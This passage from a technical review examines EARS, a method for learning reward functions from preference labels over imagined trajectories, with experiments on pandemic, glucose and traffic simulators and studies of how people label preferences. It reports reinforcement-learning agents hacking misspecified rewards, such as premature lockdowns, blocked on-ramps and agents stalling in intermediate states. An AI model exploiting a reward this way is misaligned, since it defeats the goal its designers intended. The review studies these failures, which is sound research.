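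*APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, also offers a measure based on regret, which compares the trajectories that different weights would lead to. This suits designers who care more about good behaviour than about exact weights. EARS can't use the measure because finding the best trajectory for a set of weights requires knowing what the environment allows. EARS may therefore use labels on distinctions that never arise for a real policy.

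### What connects the features to the environment

Eureka finds out whether a reward term works through training, while EARS has to determine this from text alone. EARS is connected to the environment only through the code that describes the observations, the models' judgement of what those observations can measure, and the guessed ranges.

The code is probably the most dependable part. In the grid-world study of reward code, language models stopped inventing data fields once the prompt listed all the available ones. But the pandemic task has 312 observed values, while the grid worlds have only a few, and a function that uses a real field can still treat its values as being in the wrong units. EARS doesn't run the functions on real observations, so such an error would first show up when someone trains an agent.

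The measurability check can cause problems both when it rejects a term and when it accepts one. It should reject a term for public unrest, but that leaves a designer who cares about unrest with a reward that omits it. It might also accept a term for infections when the government sees only test results, and the resulting feature would improve whenever fewer people got tested.

A missing feature is harder to notice in EARS than in methods that show the labeller real behaviour. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Dragan, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, so it changes some other part of its objective, which she didn't intend. Her push still shows that something is wrong. In EARS, the labeller sees only totals for the features the models included. If there is no feature for premature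 lockdowns, the comparisons don't show them and the labeller can't object. EARS doesn't add features after labelling begins.

*The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* describes the dilemma in surveys where people choose between described options. The estimated weights are valid only if the descriptions are comprehensive, but too many attributes make the choices too hard. The study valued 15 attributes of a lung disease. Every question included all 15, but only some groups of attributes could differ between the options. A group got more weight when its attributes could differ than when they were held equal. In EARS, both features under comparison can differ, so this bias may partly cancel out in the ratio of their weights, but nobody has checked.

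### Wrong ranges and impossible combinations

If the labeller weighs the features linearly, a wrong range wastes labels but doesn't distort the weights, because a ratio of 100 between illness and severity is the same whether the critical totals are near 1 or near 100. But real preferences probably aren't linear over such a wide range.

The simulated hospital has room for 1% of the town, so a critical total above 1.92 means it is over capacity on an average day. A labeller could reasonably think that each extra patient beyond that point is much worse, because some get no bed. If the stakeholder model allows every logically possible value of the critical share, the total can be anything up to 192, and 99% of the imagined trajectories are over capacity. Most labels would then reflect how the labeller feels about a collapsed hospital system. The fit would apply the same weight to a town whose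 hospital is within capacity, and the agent would impose too strict a lockdown. Limiting the total to a range of 0 to 4 would avoid most of this problem, but choosing that range takes some knowledge of how pandemics unfold. ReQueST can use its learned model to keep questions realistic, but EARS has only the guessed ranges.

Narrower ranges still wouldn't exclude impossible combinations, because EARS draws each total separately. It can produce a town with no rules and no illness in the middle of a pandemic, or one with many critical patients and no infections. Such combinations can help separate the effects of different outcomes on a labeller's preferences. Infections and critical cases rise and fall together in real runs, so it is hard to work out from labels on those runs which of the two the labeller minds. An imagined pair can change one and hold the other fixed. Jonker and colleagues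 warn survey designers against excluding many unrealistic combinations, because this can make some weights impossible to estimate at any sample size. Whether people can give sensible answers about such cases is an open question, according to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

### Preferences that no set of weights can express

The lockdown severity feature in the worked example already includes the power of 1.5. If the models had used the stage number itself as the feature, two days at stage 2 and one day each at stages 4 and 0 would both total 4 and get the same score under any weight. The true reward subtracts 0.07 for the first pair of days and 0.10 for the second. More labels wouldn't help, because the labeller would see the same total for both pairs.

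The penalty for premature lockdowns is a harder case because it depends on tightening and low infections occurring together. Suppose one government tightens the rules when nobody is ill and another tightens them at the peak of the outbreak. If both have the same number of tightenings and the same total infections over the run, a reward with separate features for tightenings and infections gives them the same return, even though their true penalties can differ by as much as 10. EARS can represent this preference only if the first stage produces a feature for tightening while infections are low. This feature is easy to write in Python, but the models have to generate it before any labeling begins.

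Adding more features doesn't fully solve the problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied this for chat models, and their argument also applies to a group of stakeholders. A reward with too few features has to treat different outcomes as equal, but adding enough features to tell them apart can reveal a cycle in the group's preferences. For example, two thirds of the group may prefer the first outcome to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. No single reward can reproduce all three majorities, however good its features are. EARS's linear program would then have no solution, and the Bradley–Terry fit would produce a compromise.

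A linear program with no solution is a warning sign, but it doesn't identify the cause. The labels might contain a mistake, or the labeller might have a consistent preference that isn't linear in the features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports the same ambiguity in robots that learn from people's corrections. It also warns that a reward with the wrong features can fit the data fairly well, so the remaining errors look like slight noise. The Bradley–Terry fit in EARS is especially prone to this problem because it always returns an answer and allows for some noise. The two-feature limit also hides some problems. For example, a comparison with the school feature at zero can't show whether lockdowns matter more to the labeller when schools are closed.

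### Weights that the labels leave open

Even with the right features and a perfectly consistent labeller, some weights may remain uncertain. Each comparison in EARS involves at most two features, so five features need enough comparisons to connect all five weights. A label on illness and severity doesn't help determine the penalty for changing the rules. Useless features make this worse because they take up some of the comparisons. Hospital capacity, one of the paper's examples, never changes in the simulated town. If the feature is the number of beds, its weight adds the same amount to every full-length run, but the candidate rewards can differ on that weight as long as nobody labels a comparison involving it.

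*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) deals with weights of this kind in robots that learn linear rewards from people. The robot uses statistical patterns in the teaching data to detect underspecified features, then asks about them. The method also takes the list of candidate features as given, possibly from a language model, so it can determine a weight that EARS leaves open but can't add a feature that EARS omits.

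## What the EARS experiments show

The EARS experiments run on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues used to study reward hacking. Each simulator has two ground-truth rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the experiments measure how closely EARS can reproduce them.

| Simulator | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Critical illness, strictness of the rules, changes of stage, and tightening while hardly anyone is ill | The same without the last term |
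| Glucose | Health risk from high or low blood sugar, and insulin used | Cost of insulin and emergency care |
| Traffic | Speeds close to a target, safe gaps and gentle acceleration | Average speed of all vehicles |

On the pandemic and traffic tasks, $r_2$ is the kind of reward that led agents to lock down too early and to block the on-ramp. It is still a fair target because the experiments test whether a method follows the goal it is given, even if that goal is unwise. Using two rewards per simulator also makes it harder for a method to do well by relying on a language model's own idea of a good policy.

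The score is the TAC between the learned reward and the true one on 500 trajectories. If there are no ties, the learned reward puts a fraction (1 + TAC)/2 of trajectory pairs in the right order, so a score of 0 means 50% of pairs, the same as guessing at random, 0.5 means 75% and 0.9 means 95%. Most results are averages over three seeds, and each seed repeats the whole method, including everything the language models write.

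### Realistic and privileged descriptions

The main baseline is direct prompting, which the team ran in three versions. In the first, the language model gets the task and the available observations but no statement of goals. In the second, it gets a realistic description, one that a careful person might plausibly write. Another model produced this by filling in a template from a summary of the true reward. In the third, it gets a privileged description, which a model wrote after reading the code of the true reward. This description includes the trade-offs, and the team considers it more detailed than a real person could manage.

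The two descriptions of the pandemic $r_1$ differ in how precisely they state trade-offs. The realistic one includes the advice "Be very hesitant to increase restrictions if the infection rate is currently low." In the privileged one, an extra 1% of the town in critical condition is "equivalent to increasing the normalized stage severity penalty by 1.0 unit", which is one day of the strictest lockdown.

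The realistic advice is sensible, but nobody could work out the weights from it. Under $r_1$, tightening the rules once with no visible infections carries the same penalty as a hundred days of the strictest lockdown, and a reader wouldn't infer a penalty that large from "very hesitant". The advice also puts consistency ahead of quick reactions, although the penalty for changing the rules by one stage is only a fifth of the penalty for a day of the strictest lockdown.

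The realistic description of $r_2$ has a similar problem. Its advice is to keep a slightly higher stage for a bit longer rather than lower it and immediately have to raise it again. Going from stage 2 to stage 1 and back lowers the reward by 0.04, and each day at stage 2 lowers it by 0.023 more than a day at stage 1. Leaving aside the effect on illness, staying at stage 2 is therefore better only if it lasts one extra day.

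Even the privileged descriptions leave out details. The one for the pandemic $r_1$ doesn't include the 0.5% threshold below which the political penalty applies, so the model has to supply its own threshold for a low infection rate. The one for the traffic $r_1$ omits the target speed, the minimum gap of one second and the acceleration limit. The team treats the privileged description as an upper bound on how specific a prompt can be, but a person could easily add a number like 0.5% to it.

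### Results with labels from a language model

In the most practical version of EARS, Gemini 3 Pro reads one of these descriptions and labels the imagined pairs, so the method needs neither a known reward function nor human labels. The table shows average TAC with standard errors for four of the six rewards.

| True reward | Direct prompting, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct prompting, privileged | EARS, privileged |
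|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic $r_2$ | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.19 | 0.71 ± 0.07 |
| Glucose $r_1$ | 0.27 ± 0.29 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.84 ± 0.00 |
| Glucose $r_2$ | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.12 | 0.95 ± 0.00 |
| Traffic $r_2$ | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |

EARS leads in seven of these eight comparisons, but only its lead on the glucose $r_1$ is large compared with the noise. Even there, the results of direct prompting with the realistic description varied a lot. Their standard error of 0.29 over three seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so one of the three prompts may have done as well as EARS while the other two failed.

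The penalty for death may explain part of that lead. Both glucose rewards subtract $10^{13}$ if the patient dies, so any run with a death ranks below every run without one. Suppose a directly prompted model writes a reward that subtracts 1 for every five minutes of bad blood sugar and 1,000 for a death. A patient who dies after two days then loses at most 1,576 points, while one who survives 20 days of poor control can lose 5,760, so the reward can rank the death higher. With EARS, the labeller can be asked to compare an imagined run that ends in death with one that has a high risk total, and will presumably choose survival. The cost-based $r_2$ has smaller penalties per step, so an ordinary penalty for death is more likely to be big enough.

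On the two remaining rewards, neither method reached 0.5 with either description. For the traffic $r_1$ with the realistic description, direct prompting scored 0.27 and EARS scored close to zero, which the team names as the exception to EARS's general lead. With the privileged description, direct prompting scored 0.17 and EARS scored 0.20. For the pandemic $r_1$, EARS rose to 0.32 with the privileged description. This was better than direct prompting, but EARS still put only about two pairs in three in the right order.

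### Why the traffic and pandemic rewards were hard

The formula for the traffic $r_1$ contains a trap. Its speed term is

$$c_1 = \max\left(1 - \frac{\lVert v - v^* \rVert}{v^*\sqrt{N}},\; 0\right)$$

where $v$ is the list of all $N$ vehicles' speeds, $v^*$ is the target speed, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. Squaring makes one very slow car count for more than many slightly slow ones. Here is what happens with 25 cars.

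| Situation | $c_1$ | Average speed, as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| One car stopped, the rest at the target speed | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| All cars at 90% of the target speed | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The true reward is higher when every car slows a little than when one car stops, but average speed ranks the two situations the other way. The privileged description mentions how closely the vehicles' speeds match the target, but not that the gaps are squared. If a language model implements this as the average gap from the target, the gap is 0.04 with one car stopped and 0.10 with every car slowed, so the stopped car still ranks higher. If EARS writes its speed feature this way, no weight on that feature can correct the order. The EARS paper doesn't offer this explanation, and other terms in the reward could be responsible.

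For the pandemic $r_1$, the labels are a more likely cause. According to the privileged description, one full unit of political penalty is as bad as having the entire town critically ill for a day. A language model might disregard that and label by common sense. However, the model seems to have followed an unusual goal on the glucose task, where $r_2$ counts insulin and emergency care purely as expenses and EARS scored 0.95. The missing threshold may matter more. If the model treats 5% infected as low, it will disfavor tightenings that incur no penalty under the true reward.

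### More detail helped only sometimes

Direct prompting on the traffic $r_2$ scored 0.67 with no description, 0.94 with the realistic description and 1.00 with the privileged one. That reward has a single term, so it involves no trade-off. On the glucose $r_1$, the corresponding scores were 0.16, 0.27 and 0.21. On the pandemic $r_2$, direct prompting scored slightly lower with the privileged description than with the realistic one, but the difference is within the noise.

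This pattern is surprising if wrong weights are the main weakness of LLM-written rewards. The privileged descriptions give the exact trade-offs between terms, so a model prompted with them should be able to write down the weights. Where direct prompting still failed, the problem was probably in the formulas, the thresholds or the way penalties add up over a long run. The extra detail changed EARS's scores in the table by at most 0.06, so its labeller may not have needed the exact trade-offs, or may not have used them.

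### Labels from the true reward

The team also ran EARS with the true reward function as the labeller, using either 1,000 error-free labels or 2,000 noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model. The next table compares the noisy labels with the language model's labels.

| True reward | EARS, 2,000 noisy labels from the true reward | EARS, language model with the privileged description |
|---|---|---|
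| Pandemic $r_1$ | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic $r_2$ | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Glucose $r_1$ | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Glucose $r_2$ | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Traffic $r_2$ | 0.90 | 0.97 |

With labels from the true reward, EARS did much better than direct prompting where direct prompting did poorly, and slightly worse where direct prompting already did well. On the glucose $r_2$, for example, EARS scored 0.71, while direct prompting scored 0.79 and 0.84 from a description alone.

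The language model's labels beat labels from the true reward on three of the five rewards, most likely because the true-reward labels were noisy. The simulated labeller that produces them makes random errors, mostly on close pairs, while the language model's labels are majority votes that the linear program treats as exact. The team set the noise so that the average preference probability was 0.9 on the evaluation trajectories. Imagined trajectories cover a different range, so the error rate on the labels that EARS received could have been quite different.

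On the pandemic $r_1$, the true reward's labels were far better than the language model's. This suggests that the features could support a much better reward than the one EARS learned from the language model's labels, although the simulated labeller had help that no real labeller would have.

The true reward scores real steps in the simulator, such as a change from stage 1 to stage 2 on a certain day, so it can't score an imagined run, which has no steps. The team therefore fitted a substitute reward $r_m$, which takes the totals as input, to match the true reward's ranking of trajectories as closely as possible, and used it to label the imagined pairs. The team later measured TAC on the same trajectories it had used for this fit.

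If the features include critical illness and strictness but nothing about premature tightening, the labels can distort the weight on strictness. In the evaluation runs, governments that tighten too early probably also have stricter rules on average, so $r_m$ will penalise strictness more heavily and EARS will learn this from the labels. A real stakeholder who thinks 1% of the town in critical condition is as bad as a day of strict lockdown would answer on that basis, without adjusting for the missing feature. The results with simulated labels show that EARS can recover weights that suit its features and the test runs. They are weaker evidence that it can recover what someone wants. The comparison with a language model as the labeller is a cleaner test of that.

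### Imagined runs against real ones

To test whether learning from imagined trajectories requires many more labels than learning from real ones, the team compared EARS with two methods that learn from real trajectories, Offline-RLHF and Learning To Rank Real Trajectories. The comparison used labels from the true reward and five seeds. The real trajectories came from saved versions of an agent that had trained on the true reward, so they included realistic examples of both poor and good behaviour. EARS needed far fewer labels than Offline-RLHF and generally matched or beat Learning To Rank Real Trajectories.

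The win over Offline-RLHF means little because that baseline uses a nonstandard reward model. A standard preference-fitted reward applies one network to every step and adds up the results. According to the implementation details, Offline-RLHF instead joins all the steps of a run into one long input, which its network gives a single score.

| Simulator | Values observed per step | Steps | Inputs to Offline-RLHF | Inputs to the ranking method |
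|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 312 | 192 | 59,904 | 312 |
| Glucose | 96 | 5,760 | 552,960 | 96 |
| Traffic | 50 | 300 | 15,000 | 50 |

The first layer of the glucose network has 64 units and more than 35 million weights. The network would have to learn separately that low blood sugar is bad at step 100 and that it is bad at step 101. The team rescaled the inputs for the ranking method but not for this one.

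The ranking method is a better comparison. It adds up each observed value over the run and learns a score from the totals, which is close to what EARS does, although the score can only rank runs and can't serve as a reward for single steps. But EARS uses features that a language model designed for the task instead of raw observations, and it chooses pairs on which its candidate rewards disagree instead of getting random ones. EARS could have done well because of its features or its choice of pairs, even if imagined runs are less informative than real ones. Giving the ranking method the same designed features would separate these effects.

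EARS did much worse without the feature-writing stage. When the team skipped it and had EARS draw imagined totals for the raw observations, TAC fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on the glucose $r_1$ and from 0.71 to 0.07 on $r_2$. TAC also fell sharply on both pandemic rewards, to about zero for $r_2$. The team compares this to the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks out surprises gets stuck watching static. Candidate rewards differ widely in how they treat irrelevant observations, so EARS keeps choosing pairs that differ in those observations.

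There are also too many observations for 2,000 labels to cover. If each pair can differ in only two of the 312 values, there are 48,516 combinations of values to compare, and the labels cover at most about 4% of them. With five designed features, there would be only ten combinations.

A linear reward on raw readings also can't express some goals. Under the glucose $r_1$, the health penalty is zero at a blood sugar of about 139 mg/dL and 25 per step at either 70 or 280. A patient who stays at 175 has a penalty of 2.8 per step. One who spends half the time at 70 and half at 280 has a penalty about nine times as large, but the same total blood sugar, so a linear reward on blood sugar scores the two patients equally. The designed features can include the distance from a healthy level, which solves the problem before any labelling starts.

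### What direct prompting went without

The EARS experiments leave out the trial-based revisions that Eureka and Text2Reward use, because the EARS setting rules out running the environment. This makes the comparison fair for a hospital or government that can't run trials, but it doesn't show that EARS would beat Eureka on a task with a usable simulator and a trusted fitness function.

Direct prompting could also have included revisions that need no environment. A model could test its own code on a few made-up runs, compare the returns with the description and correct the weights. This would probably catch the reward that scores an early death above poor blood sugar control. The model could also write 20 rewards and keep the one that agrees most with the others, which might help a lot if one prompt in three already produces a working reward.

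Besides using preferences, EARS differs from direct prompting in having a separate stage for writing and screening features. A useful test would be to keep those features and ask the language model to choose the weights directly. If that did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from the feature stage rather than the preference labels.

Labelling accounts for most of the computation in EARS. At three calls per pair, 1,000 labels take 3,000 calls to the language model, compared with one for a directly prompted reward. The team acknowledges that EARS needs substantially more calls. Fitting the weights needs only an ordinary processor. A few thousand short calls may still take less computation than hundreds of training runs in a slow simulator.

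### Agreement on rankings and the behaviour of trained agents

The EARS team relied on TAC and did not train any agents on the learned rewards. The team says that training in these simulators takes a lot of computation, and that finding the best policy for a reward is intractable with such long runs and continuous observations. It also says it aimed to produce rewards that match a goal, which TAC measures directly, rather than rewards that are easy to train on.

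Training agents would have been feasible, though. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained many agents in all three simulators for their 2025 work on reward repair. Each pandemic agent trained for 384,000 simulated days, or 2,000 runs of the epidemic. The comparison between EARS and direct prompting with descriptions would require 72 agents, one for each reward (six true rewards, two descriptions, two methods and three seeds).

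Muslimani and colleagues' two user studies give some support for using TAC as a stand-in, since people who saw TAC scores ended up with rewards that trained better agents. In the Lunar Lander study, however, Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight features were enough to express the goal, so participants only had to find the weights. In EARS, a feature can be missing, and the ranking may still look good because another feature usually varies with the missing one.

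Learning a reward from preferences went wrong in the tomato-watering task from the reward-repair study, where the true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a reward from scratch to 1,800 preference labels. In many of the pairs, the preferred run was the one that visited more tomatoes, so the fitted reward gave points for stepping onto a tomato square, whether or not the agent had visited it before. The agent trained on this reward stayed at one tomato.

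A theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues makes the general problem more precise. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a candidate reward and the true one on the steps that a starting policy takes. Let $\Delta_{\text{cand}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be a new agent's improvement over that policy under each reward, in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{cand}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

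where $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the agent is in each of its usual situations 100 times as often as the starting policy was, $\chi^2$ is 99. With a correlation of 0.9, the candidate reward then has to improve by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. With a correlation of 0.99, it still has to improve by 1.4. The bound doesn't mean that such an agent will do badly, and it uses correlation between single steps instead of TAC. But it shows why close agreement on familiar behaviour gives little assurance about an agent that behaves very differently.

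Pan and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They measured the correlation between wrong and true rewards over 30 runs, for agents at the start of training and for fully trained ones. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, but the agents still hacked the reward. The average-speed reward on the on-ramp task had a negative correlation, however, so a ranking test on those runs would have caught the problem.

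The choice of test runs matters more than their number. In their grid world, Muslimani and colleagues found that TAC scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, so 500 should be plenty. They recommend including very different behaviours, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. For EARS, the most informative runs would come from agents trained on the learned rewards, because those agents would find any loopholes.

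Even a perfect TAC shows only that a reward matches the stated goal, which may itself be a poor one. On the traffic $r_2$, both methods came close to reproducing a reward for average speed, the one that led to blocked on-ramps. The realistic description of that goal even allows a car to wait briefly on the ramp if this prevents a jam on the highway. A designer who wants short commutes but describes the goal as fast traffic would get a reward that has a high TAC and still leads to blocked ramps.

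### No person gave any labels

Every label in these experiments came from a reward function or a language model. The team suggests a study with domain experts as the next step.

The number of labels would also be a burden for a human labeller, since at 20 seconds a pair, 1,000 labels take about five and a half hours and 2,000 take about eleven. In the experiments, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the features and labelled the pairs, so it was likely to interpret the features as intended. A health official would first have to work out what a severity total of 40 over 192 days means, and then decide whether it is worse than a critical-illness total of 1.

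## Errors in preference labels from people and from language models

A health official who compares two imagined lockdowns has to decide what "better" means before giving a label. The Bradley–Terry fit assumes that the labeller adds up the reward in each option and usually picks the larger sum, while the linear program in EARS assumes that the labeller always does. Nobody has tested EARS with human labels, so the evidence on how people choose comes from other studies.

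A Bradley–Terry fit can handle random labelling mistakes, but if a labeller consistently uses a different criterion, the fit converges to the wrong weights, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the standard assumption the partial-return model. It says that people compare the sums of the rewards inside the clips they see. Their alternative is the regret model, in which people judge how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If the environment has no randomness, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

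$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of a state, meaning the most reward the agent could still collect from there. The probability of preferring A to B follows the usual S-shaped curve, with regret(B) − regret(A) in place of the difference in returns.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and it is now five steps away. Two clips show it taking two steps.

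| Path | Reward in the clip | Value at the start | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose either path with equal probability, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the path towards the goal 98% of the time. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), uses a pair with the same returns and the same regret of 4, and suggests that its readers will probably favor the regret model too.

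The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher reward so far, because only the second has been penalized for damage. A one-week clip of the pandemic task could have the same problem, because a government that lifts every restriction during an outbreak looks good for a few days, before the critical cases appear.

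Knox and colleagues collected preference labels from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a grid world in which a vehicle makes deliveries. The regret model predicted these labels better than the partial-return model did, and rewards fitted with it led to better policies. But calculating regret requires the best achievable return from each state. That return depends on how the environment behaves and has to be estimated again whenever the candidate reward changes, so a method that never uses the environment, such as EARS, can't calculate regret.

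Fitting a reward using partial return can produce a bad reward even when people do choose clips by partial return. Suppose every step in the example above earned 2 more points, so that each step gained 1 point instead of losing 1. Both clips would gain 4 points and no label would change, so the labels would fit both rewards equally well, but under the new reward the agent would do best by never reaching the goal. In grid worlds where runs end at different times, Knox and colleagues found that rewards fitted using partial return performed catastrophically without a workaround for this problem.

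Error-free labels cause another problem when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal odds. A labeller who compares outcomes will always rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. That ranking is the same whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the risk is only worth taking if the win exceeds 10. Noisy labels would help, because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap between the outcomes' values. EARS does not need the noise if it varies the amounts, as it did when the ratio of illness to lockdown severity was bounded between 80 and 110 using two labels.

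The two models agree if both runs start in the same state, continue to the end, and involve no randomness. An imagined trajectory in EARS covers a whole run, so it should avoid much of the disagreement, as long as the labeller accepts that the totals include everything that matters.

### Means mistaken for ends

When people choose a clip because of where it leads, a partial-return fit attributes the choice to something inside the clip. The fitted reward function then rewards the agent for being in promising states. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can be disastrous, even though designers add intermediate rewards on purpose to speed up learning.

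The paper's example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it gets no reward. Each attempt to leave has a small chance of moving it to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state. The numbers below assume that an attempt to leave succeeds one time in 100 and that the goal gives 100 points.

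| State | True reward | Reward with a small error | Reward fitted to choices between single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 1 | 97 |
| Goal | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Best policy for this reward | Keep going to the goal | Stay in the intermediate state | Stay in the intermediate state |
| True reward per step | 0.97 | −1 | −1 |

A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. If the intermediate state has a reward of 1 instead of −1, staying there earns 1 point per step, while the circuit earns only 0.99. This 2-point error, in a task where the goal is worth 100, is enough to produce the worst possible policy.

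The last column comes from a theorem about labels. If people compare single steps from the same state and consider the value of the state each step leads to, the standard fit with unlimited data recovers each state's value, up to a constant, instead of its reward. The intermediate state is one step from the goal, so its value is nearly as high as the goal's, and an agent that stays there collects that value as reward at every step.

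This failure requires a goal that the agent can't revisit often and a low-reward state on the way to it where the agent can stay. Marklund and colleagues give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a reward fitted to preferences climbed to the top rung and stayed there, which suggests that the effect isn't confined to toy problems. The theorem about labels applies more generally, but the theorems that prove severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of the error is probably too strict for real tasks.

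Longer clips reduce the error because more of what people anticipate happens inside the clip. Another approach is to model the anticipation. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, scores each clip by adding its rewards to the value of its last state, and estimates both the rewards and the values from people's choices.

Imagined trajectories have no last state, but a labeller may still care about one feature only because it leads to another. Suppose EARS has separate features for infections and critical illness, and the labeller minds infections only because about a tenth of them become critical. A pair that compares infections with lockdown severity sets critical illness to zero in both options. A labeller who takes the zero literally should ignore the infections, but one who doesn't quite believe it will count them as future critical cases, and the fit will give infections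 a weight of −1 if critical illness has −10. In a real run, each critical case then lowers the total reward by 10 points directly and by about 10 more through the infections that preceded it. The effect is the same as changing the weight on critical illness from −10 to −20, which was enough to make the strict lockdown score best in the table at the start of this reference.

Another remedy is to use the labels for reward shaping. Systems such as RL-VLM-F ask a vision language model which of two images is closer to the goal, so the labels already describe the value of a state. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) fit a network to labels of this kind and scale its output to a number $\Phi$ between 0 and 0.9. The agent gets 1 point for finishing the task, plus a potential-based shaping reward, the safe kind, with $\Phi$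 as the potential. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with a $\Phi$ of 0.9 loses 0.009 per step, so it has no reason to remain there.

Wrong labels can't change the goal with this kind of shaping, so Müller and Kudenko could use a small, cheap vision-language model. Its less accurate labels still sped up learning on simulated robot tasks. They also tried a loss function that Luu and colleagues had favoured because it is less sensitive to wrong labels, but it didn't improve performance. But the method needs a trustworthy signal for success, and it can't determine how much a day of lockdown should count against a day of illness.

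### Changing how people choose

If people don't choose the way the fit assumes, researchers can change the fit or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose in the delivery game. All participants first learned how the game is scored, so the experiments varied only how people turned a known reward into a preference. Each group was meant to base its preferences on either partial return or regret.

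The researchers tested three interventions. In the first, they displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of the two and base their choices on it. In the third, they changed only the question. The control groups were asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

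| Intervention | Target | People (intervention, control) | Shift towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
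| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | None |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Small (p < 0.05) |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | Small, not significant |

The tests compare individual labels, but labels from the same person aren't independent. With nine or ten people per group, the p-values are probably too low.

In the other game, people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than people trained on partial return. Training could also shift their choices less, because the control group's choices were already closer to regret than the partial-return group's choices were to partial return after training. This agrees with the 2022 finding that people tend to judge decisions when left to themselves.

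In a further experiment, with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the rewards along a path and the place where it ends. The wording didn't shift people significantly towards that criterion. It did shift them significantly towards regret, which was unintended and suggests that the effect of a change in wording is hard to predict.

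Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also fitted rewards to the labels and checked how often the resulting policy was near-optimal. The intervention helped in most conditions. The clearest exception was the group trained on partial return in the same game, whose labels followed the target model closely but produced fitted rewards that did worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the kind of ambiguity described above, in which different rewards explain the same labels, so even labels that match the model may not be enough to identify the reward.

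These results are fairly encouraging for imagined trajectories. EARS needs labels based on returns, and training people to use partial return carried over to a new game. A health official could practise on a simple game with a known score before labelling lockdowns. People also used the displayed numbers without being told to, and an imagined trajectory consists only of numbers, with no decisions to judge. But the experiment displayed a single score for each path, while EARS can display only the separate totals because the weights haven't been learned yet. The official therefore still has the hard task of weighing the totals against each other. It would be easy to tell the official that the totals are final and nothing follows the run, though the effect of wording alone might be small.

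### Can non-experts write a reward directly?

Preference labels are worth collecting only if people can't write down the reward they want. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people can do this in *Goals vs. Rewards*, with 30 participants recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger and has to recharge.

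Fifteen people watched a video of the behaviour they had to specify. They specified it as a goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward by filling in a table of points for taking an action while a fact is true. Another fifteen people saw a finished goal or reward and picked which of three videos it would lead to. Each person did three tasks, which gives 45 answers per format.

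| Test | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the behaviour | 18% | 47% |
| Specify it, with videos that highlight facts becoming false (5 people) | 73% | 67% |
| Specify it, with points for facts alone (15 people, suitcase task) | 67% | 67% |
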